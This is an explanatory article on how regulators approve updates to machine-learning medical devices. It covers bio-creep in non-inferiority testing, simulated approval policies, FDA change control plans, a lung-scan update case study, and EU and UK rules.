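### How acceptable losses add up

If each update may lower the AUROC by up to 0.01 compared with the last version, ten updates can take a model from 0.80 to 0.70. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one before. Testing on more patients doesn't prevent it, because even with a very large test set, a version whose true AUROC is 0.009 lower will almost always pass.

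Comparing each version with the original instead would keep the AUROC at 0.79 or above. But if earlier updates had raised it to 0.88, one bad update could lose the entire gain. Comparing with both the original and the last version would only slow that loss to 0.01 per update. Comparing with every approved version would keep the AUROC at 0.87 or above.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated policies for approving model updates. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it flags) and specificity were each at most 5 points lower than the reference version's and at least one was higher. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from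 version to version. Each update looked acceptable on its own, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

These are the results for specificity. Those for sensitivity were almost identical.

| Policy | Proposals slowly worsen (final) | Proposals improve, then worsen and improve in turn (final) | Every proposal is much better (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
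| Accept everything | Uninformative | 0.712 | 0.790 |
| Compare with last version | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| Compare with original | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Compare with all approved versions, fixed error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Same, but proven improvements add to the budget | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

In one simulation, comparing each update only with the last version let specificity fall by almost 7 points over about nine updates. The same policy did well in the other two simulations, so the danger depends on what the maker proposes. Feng and colleagues point out that a well-meaning maker could propose a series of worse models by simplifying the product to cut costs or by repeatedly overfitting.

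The last two policies limit chance errors as well as creep. Their error budget caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any 15 periods. With one proposal per period and the budget split equally, each proposal would be tested at a significance level of about 0.013 instead of the usual 0.05. The policy compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. This caution makes good updates take longer to pass, which is why the two policies have lower averages in the last column.

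These guarantees assume that patients don't change. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, the fixed-budget policy averaged a specificity of 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. Because drift can cause this kind of reversal, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) calls for approval methods that work when the population changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review a model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

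### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA has traditionally required a new submission for significant changes to a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a 2022 law allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without another submission.

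The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends a plan with three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 version describes in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they will differ between hospitals.
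- The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, tests with pass criteria set in advance, and how the maker will release updates and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover retraining on new data from the same population, support for another make of scanner, a limited new input such as age, or use in a specific subgroup. It can't change the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission, generally including changes to the plan itself.

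The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, using data kept separate from training. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorized plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

Testing against both versions limits the total loss from the original but doesn't fully protect later gains, as the example with an AUROC of 0.88 showed. As another safeguard, when a device is cleared by comparison with an existing product, the FDA requires its maker to use the version of that product from before any changes under the product's plan. A modified version can become the reference only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

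### An update to a lung-scan system

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under one of these plans. Version 2 adds age, sex and a breathing test, and the system uses version 1 when these data are missing. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

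Both versions were tested on the 300 patients used to validate version 1. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 passed non-inferiority tests with a margin of 10 percentage points. That margin is wide for sensitivity. Version 1 found only 34 of the 83 patients with IPF, and a 10-point loss would mean missing about eight more.

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so 10 predictions changed. The published figures imply that eight changes corrected errors and two introduced them. If each change were equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between versions, but that figure matches a comparison of how often each version predicted IPF (63 times for both) rather than their accuracy.

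The test measured retention better than plasticity. The patients came from registries and trials that ran from 2005 to 2018, so the results can't show how the update performs on today's patients. Some groups were very small. Only eight patients with IPF lacked the breathing test, and the system found five of them (confidence interval 31% to 86%). The plan required evidence of non-inferiority in subgroups before release, but the article describes its subgroup analyses as exploratory.

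### How often makers retrain their devices

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that manufacturers reported retraining under 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices on new data. They reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter of the devices. Any unreported retraining would not appear in the count.

In newer studies, researchers count change control plans instead. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Public documents for 72% of these plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users.

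*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. The two studies probably used different lists of devices or different ways of identifying a plan. Neither count shows how many makers have retrained a model, because a maker may never use its plan.

### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

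The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules, after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. For systems that keep learning after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the maker specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires makers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

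Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk under the Act. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, makers must still follow EU medical device law, which has its own approval rules for changes that could affect safety or performance.

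The UK medicines regulator's expert group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Size can mean a fall in AUROC, a calibration error or the number of patients whose care would change. Makers would set a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance. Sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system might justify suspending it, while slow, small drift in a screening system might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

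The group gives no numerical thresholds because the acceptable risk depends on how doctors use the model. Its diagram shows drift returning to zero after each intervention, which is optimistic. In the Perth simulation, for example, the error kept growing over six years despite regular retraining. The group's recommendations are not binding, but Rotalinti and colleagues intend them to help makers write change control plans.

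### Static models or unsafe updates

The case against strict approval rules is that they leave patients with outdated models. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay beneficial improvements. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a single fixed approval does not suit software that learns from new data. In an example from Wu and colleagues, models that detect a collapsed lung lost up to 0.18 in AUROC at new hospitals, and retraining on local data recovered up to 0.23.

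The same experiment also supports caution, because retraining on data from new hospitals substantially worsened performance at the original one. If makers could release such an update everywhere without testing it, they might harm patients whom the old version served well. Makers also have commercial reasons to change a product. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that frequent changes can make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it, and can help the maker sell a supposedly improved version.

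Regulation may not be the main reason that makers rarely retrain their models. Many makers updated their devices with new functions or claims, so the rules did not prevent updates in general. Few makers have adopted change control plans, even though these plans reduce the need for new submissions, and Dabek and colleagues say the barriers remain unidentified. One may be the cost of collecting data from recent patients with reliable diagnoses, which a maker would need for a safe update under any rules.

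In their article on hospital quality improvement, Feng and colleagues argue that an independent body should monitor performance, because a maker has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product. They suggest that hospitals could make local adjustments while makers handle larger updates that need data from many sites. Approval could be divided the same way. A hospital that changes only the intercept does not change how patients are ranked, so it could reasonably work under a standing plan that limits the size of the change. A refit can change any patient's prediction, so it needs the full set of release tests.
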